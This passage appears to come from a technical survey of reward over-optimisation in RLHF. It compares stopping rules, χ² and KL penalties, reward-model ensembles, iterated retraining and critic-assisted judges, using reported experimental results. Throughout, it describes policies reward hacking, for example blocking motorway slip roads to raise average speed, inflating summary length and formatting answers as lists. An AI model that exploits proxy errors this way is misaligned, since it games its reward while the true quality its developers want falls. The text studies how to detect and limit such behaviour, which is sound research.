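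An optimiser that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which can lower the true reward while still raising the proxy. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

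Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ.

Here cos φ is the proxy's gain from a step divided by its gain from an equally long step in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. With θ = 30°, the developer should stop when this ratio drops below one half. At φ = 45°, the proxy rises at 71% of its maximum rate and the true reward at no less than 26% of its own. At φ = 70°, the proxy still rises at 34% of its maximum rate, but the true reward might be falling at up to 17% of its own.

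Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds such as grid mazes, with 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the combinations. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall. However, it stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

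The guarantee fails if the developer's θ is too small, and the rule stops optimisation even sooner if θ is too large. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or the amount of data behind a learned reward.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it matches the goal in familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations a trusted policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the trusted policy achieves. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed used its cars to block a motorway's slip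 roads, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck.

A short calculation shows how far one can trust such a proxy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the trusted policy's average. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². When the policy changes, the average error can grow, but only to √((1 − r²)χ²). The χ² divergence is the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the new and trusted policies. It follows that

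true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes that the proxy scores follow a bell curve.

| n | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.51 | −0.61 | −7.1 |

A negative figure means the true reward might fall. With independent normal errors and r = 0.9, best-of-100 would gain about 2.3, but the guarantee has to cover every kind of error consistent with the correlation.

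Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of σ√(1 − r²)√χ² from the proxy, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, χ² increases much more when a policy does things that the trusted policy almost never does. In the earlier example, where a policy spends 1% of its outputs on ones that the trusted policy produces one time in a billion, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but χ² is about 100,000. Second, the penalty covers the situations the policy reaches as well as its actions. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every step stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far out of range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalising situations and penalising actions are equivalent.

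The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, on each task's own scale. Higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
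| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the trusted one. The χ² penalty made the greatest difference for blood sugar, where it recovered most of the possible improvement. In pandemic control it recovered only about a tenth, and for the chatbot its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer could not choose the strength this way without measuring that reward.

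Both methods need a limit on the proxy's error because nobody can tell from the proxy's scores alone whether they are right. Without a limit, any step that raises the proxy score might lower the true reward. If the angle θ is 90 degrees, the stopping rule allows no step, and as the correlation r approaches zero, the inequality's guarantee disappears. The correlation is easier to estimate than the angle because it requires expert scores only for the trusted policy's ordinary behaviour.

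The same kind of data can help a developer choose the strength of a KL penalty, which had the same effect on true quality as early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula as DPO, in which the best policy under a penalty of weight λ reweights each output in proportion to e^(s/λ), where s is the output's score. The gain in true reward therefore equals the covariance between true reward and e^(s/λ) across the starting policy's outputs, divided by the average of e^(s/λ). A developer with true scores for a sample of those outputs can estimate the gain for each λ before training.

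The formula also shows why weak penalties are dangerous. If the proxy overrates an output by 3 points, the output gets about 20 times too much weight at λ = 1 and about 400 times too much at λ = 0.5, before rescaling. When the proxy was also the measure of success, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt. Weak penalties required more outputs because the estimates then depend on a few rare ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the method on a flawed proxy.

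### Why overestimates do more harm

A distance penalty discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, including behaviour that the proxy scores correctly. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, examined which errors actually matter. Let f(x) be the true value of a choice x and g(x) its proxy score. Let x* be the best choice and x̂ the one with the highest proxy score. They proved that the loss from trusting the proxy, f(x*) − f(x̂), is at most

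min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]} + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

The minimum is small if there is at least one good choice that the proxy does not badly underrate, but the maximum is small only if the proxy does not badly overrate any choice.

Suppose a school picks the essay with the highest mark out of 1,000, and the best is worth 15 points. One examiner underrates nearly all of them but correctly gives 14.5 to one essay, her highest mark, so the school's pick is half a point below the best. Another examiner marks 999 essays perfectly but gives 16 to one that is worth 8, so the school's pick is seven points below the best. The second examiner is far worse for picking the best essay despite being far more accurate on average. Buckman and colleagues add that in most real tasks bad policies greatly outnumber good ones, so a badly overrated policy is probably a bad one.

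A pessimistic method subtracts from each score an estimate of how much too high it might be. If the subtraction is always large enough, nothing is overrated and the last term disappears. The method also underrates some choices, but this matters only if it underrates all the good ones. A distance penalty is a crude form of pessimism in which the estimated uncertainty depends only on how far a policy departs from the one that produced the data. Even with unlimited data, a distance penalty can keep the policy away from the best choice, whereas a penalty based on actual uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

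### Ensembles of reward models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. It combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

For example, suppose four reward models give one answer 2 points and a fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean (3 against 2.5), but the second ranks higher if answers are judged by their lowest score (2.5 against 2) or by the mean minus half the variance (2.5 against 1).

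As in Gao's experiments, a larger reward model served as ground truth. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to simulate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when labels were flipped. The two pessimistic methods showed no over-optimisation, but using the mean of the ensemble's scores did when labels were flipped.

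Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic ensembles reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preference data from people and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, the long first stage of training on general text, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. With best-of-n in a summarising task, the policy beat its starting point 85.3% of the time using a single reward model, 87.3% using a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% using a separate-pretraining one.

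All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two that were pretrained separately chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. This disagreement makes an ensemble useful, and accuracy on the original data does not reveal it.

Ensembles did not stop every kind of reward hacking. Under reinforcement learning, the share of a chatbot's answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about half. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about close calls but often extrapolate in the same way when outputs look very different from the training data.

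Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the true reward from training on the mean of n reward models approaches the true reward from training on the mean of infinitely many such models. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the infinite mean is correct, the ensemble approaches the ideal result, but averaging does not remove a bias that the models share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, both with a standard deviation of 1. The error then has a standard deviation of 1.41 for a single model and 1.10 for the mean of five, and no ensemble can bring it below 1.

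### Retraining on the policy's current outputs

Correcting a mistake that the reward models share requires new evidence from outside them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows that this evidence is needed for comparisons between high-scoring answers. The paper's reward models predicted people's choices well overall, and when a model gave an 80% probability that people would prefer one answer, they did so about 80% of the time. But accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and it fell further as the threshold rose.

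Bai and colleagues give three reasons for this loss of discriminative power. Sophisticated answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers have similar scores. Retraining on new data can fix the shortage of good examples, but it cannot remove the last problem, which is range restriction.

They also split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained the policy against the first model. Both models gave the policy similar scores at first, but the second model's scores later fell behind, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors particular to the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this. Errors common to both halves would not show up in this test.

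The remedy is to repeat the whole cycle. The current policy writes new answers, people compare them, and engineers retrain the reward model before training the policy again. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this effective but expensive and slow.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The gap between the proxy and true scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains became small after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four.

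Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. In the first round, the true score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances. Some of that improvement comes from having four times as much data. The freshness of the data also matters, since reward models trained only on the newest comparisons did much better than those from the first round, with no more data.

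The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, and Bai's team had done the same. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised in the second round and never recovered. Its outputs had become less varied, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already over-optimised.

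Retraining assumes that raters can still tell which of two current outputs is better. In the simulation they always could, because the large reward model defined which output was better. In the shelf-life study of trained judges, an answer key defined this.

### Updating a reward model without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to avoid the cost of new labels. Their reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input along with each answer. At every training step, they treat the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and train the reward model on that pair. The updates take little compute because they change only a small added module and the final scoring layer. A further term in the loss encourages the model to make one answer in each group stand out.

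The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies. The win rates include a correction for length.

| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen, after extra training on real preference labels | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.0% |
| Full method, with noise in place of the activations | 25.4% |
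| Full method | 34.5% |

The comparison with noise suggests that the activations carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

Even so, the new labels come from the reward model's own scores. If it scores the worse of two answers higher, the update reinforces that error unless the activations point to the better answer, much as when a model trains on its own majority vote. The method adapts the reward model to a changing policy, but it does not independently check whether the top-scoring answer is the best. The win rates were measured on finished models, so they do not show whether longer training would lower true quality.

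### A critic for a weaker judge

A developer can give the judge better evidence instead of retraining it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a question and argued for its answer. The same kind of model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, the judge, read the exchange and decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge read only the answering model's side.

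The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all with answers the researchers could check. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself.

| Strong model, judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
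|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are within the noise. The first pair has a range because the judge was given two different instructions. Where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, mostly without rejecting more of the right ones. This matters in training because a policy learns from every wrong answer that earns a reward.

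In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its opinion instead of checking it. These two problems occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

The successful judges ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1. They had effectively learned to reproduce its judgements, including its mistakes. Most of those mistakes were wrong answers that the critic marked as correct, as one might expect when a model checks the work of another copy of itself.

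Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. On 94 to 99% of answers, the judge gave the same verdict after only the opening statements as after the full debate, so a single critique brings nearly all the benefit with less computation. A second model arguing for the answer did not bring the same benefit as a critic.

The limit on label savings applies to judges that are no more accurate than the system they mark, and a good critic can make a judge more accurate than that. But a developer needs answers of known correctness to check whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues also did not train a policy on the resulting verdicts, so it remains unknown whether a policy would learn to write wrong answers that both critic and judge accept.

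### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Remedy | Flat signal | Noisy signal | Reversed signal | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a distance penalty | Adds no information | Limits selection for lucky errors | Limits the damage | A bound on the proxy's error |
| Ensemble | No help if all members tie | Averages out independent errors | Helps only where members disagree | The original comparisons, and a check for shared errors |
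| Retraining on current outputs | Helps if raters see a difference | Helps | Corrects mistakes that raters recognise | New comparisons in every round |
| Critic | Helps if it finds a real flaw | Helps if it is more reliable than the judge | Helps if it is right where the judge is wrong | Test answers of known correctness |

If the school examiner marks essays of quality 9 below those of quality 8, early stopping would keep the essays at about 8. A panel of examiners who all mistake unusual structure for error would produce the same wrong ranking, with more confidence. Retraining the examiner on pairs of essays from this range could correct the ranking, provided the teachers who label the pairs can recognise the better essay.

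When a reward signal no longer distinguishes between answers, developers have to measure something new. They can use excellent answers to refine a rubric, adding criteria that separate answers with equal scores. Skipping groups of answers with identical rewards saves effort but doesn't help the reward distinguish between them.

A fresh set of expert comparisons between current outputs can show which failure has occurred, which helps because the remedies differ. The reversed examiner ranks an 8 and a 9 correctly only 14% of the time, and 20 pairs are usually enough to distinguish that from a coin toss. The noisy examiner is right 56% of the time, so it takes roughly 270 pairs to distinguish it from the flat one. Another way to separate these two is to have the examiner read each essay several times and check whether averaging the scores improves the order.
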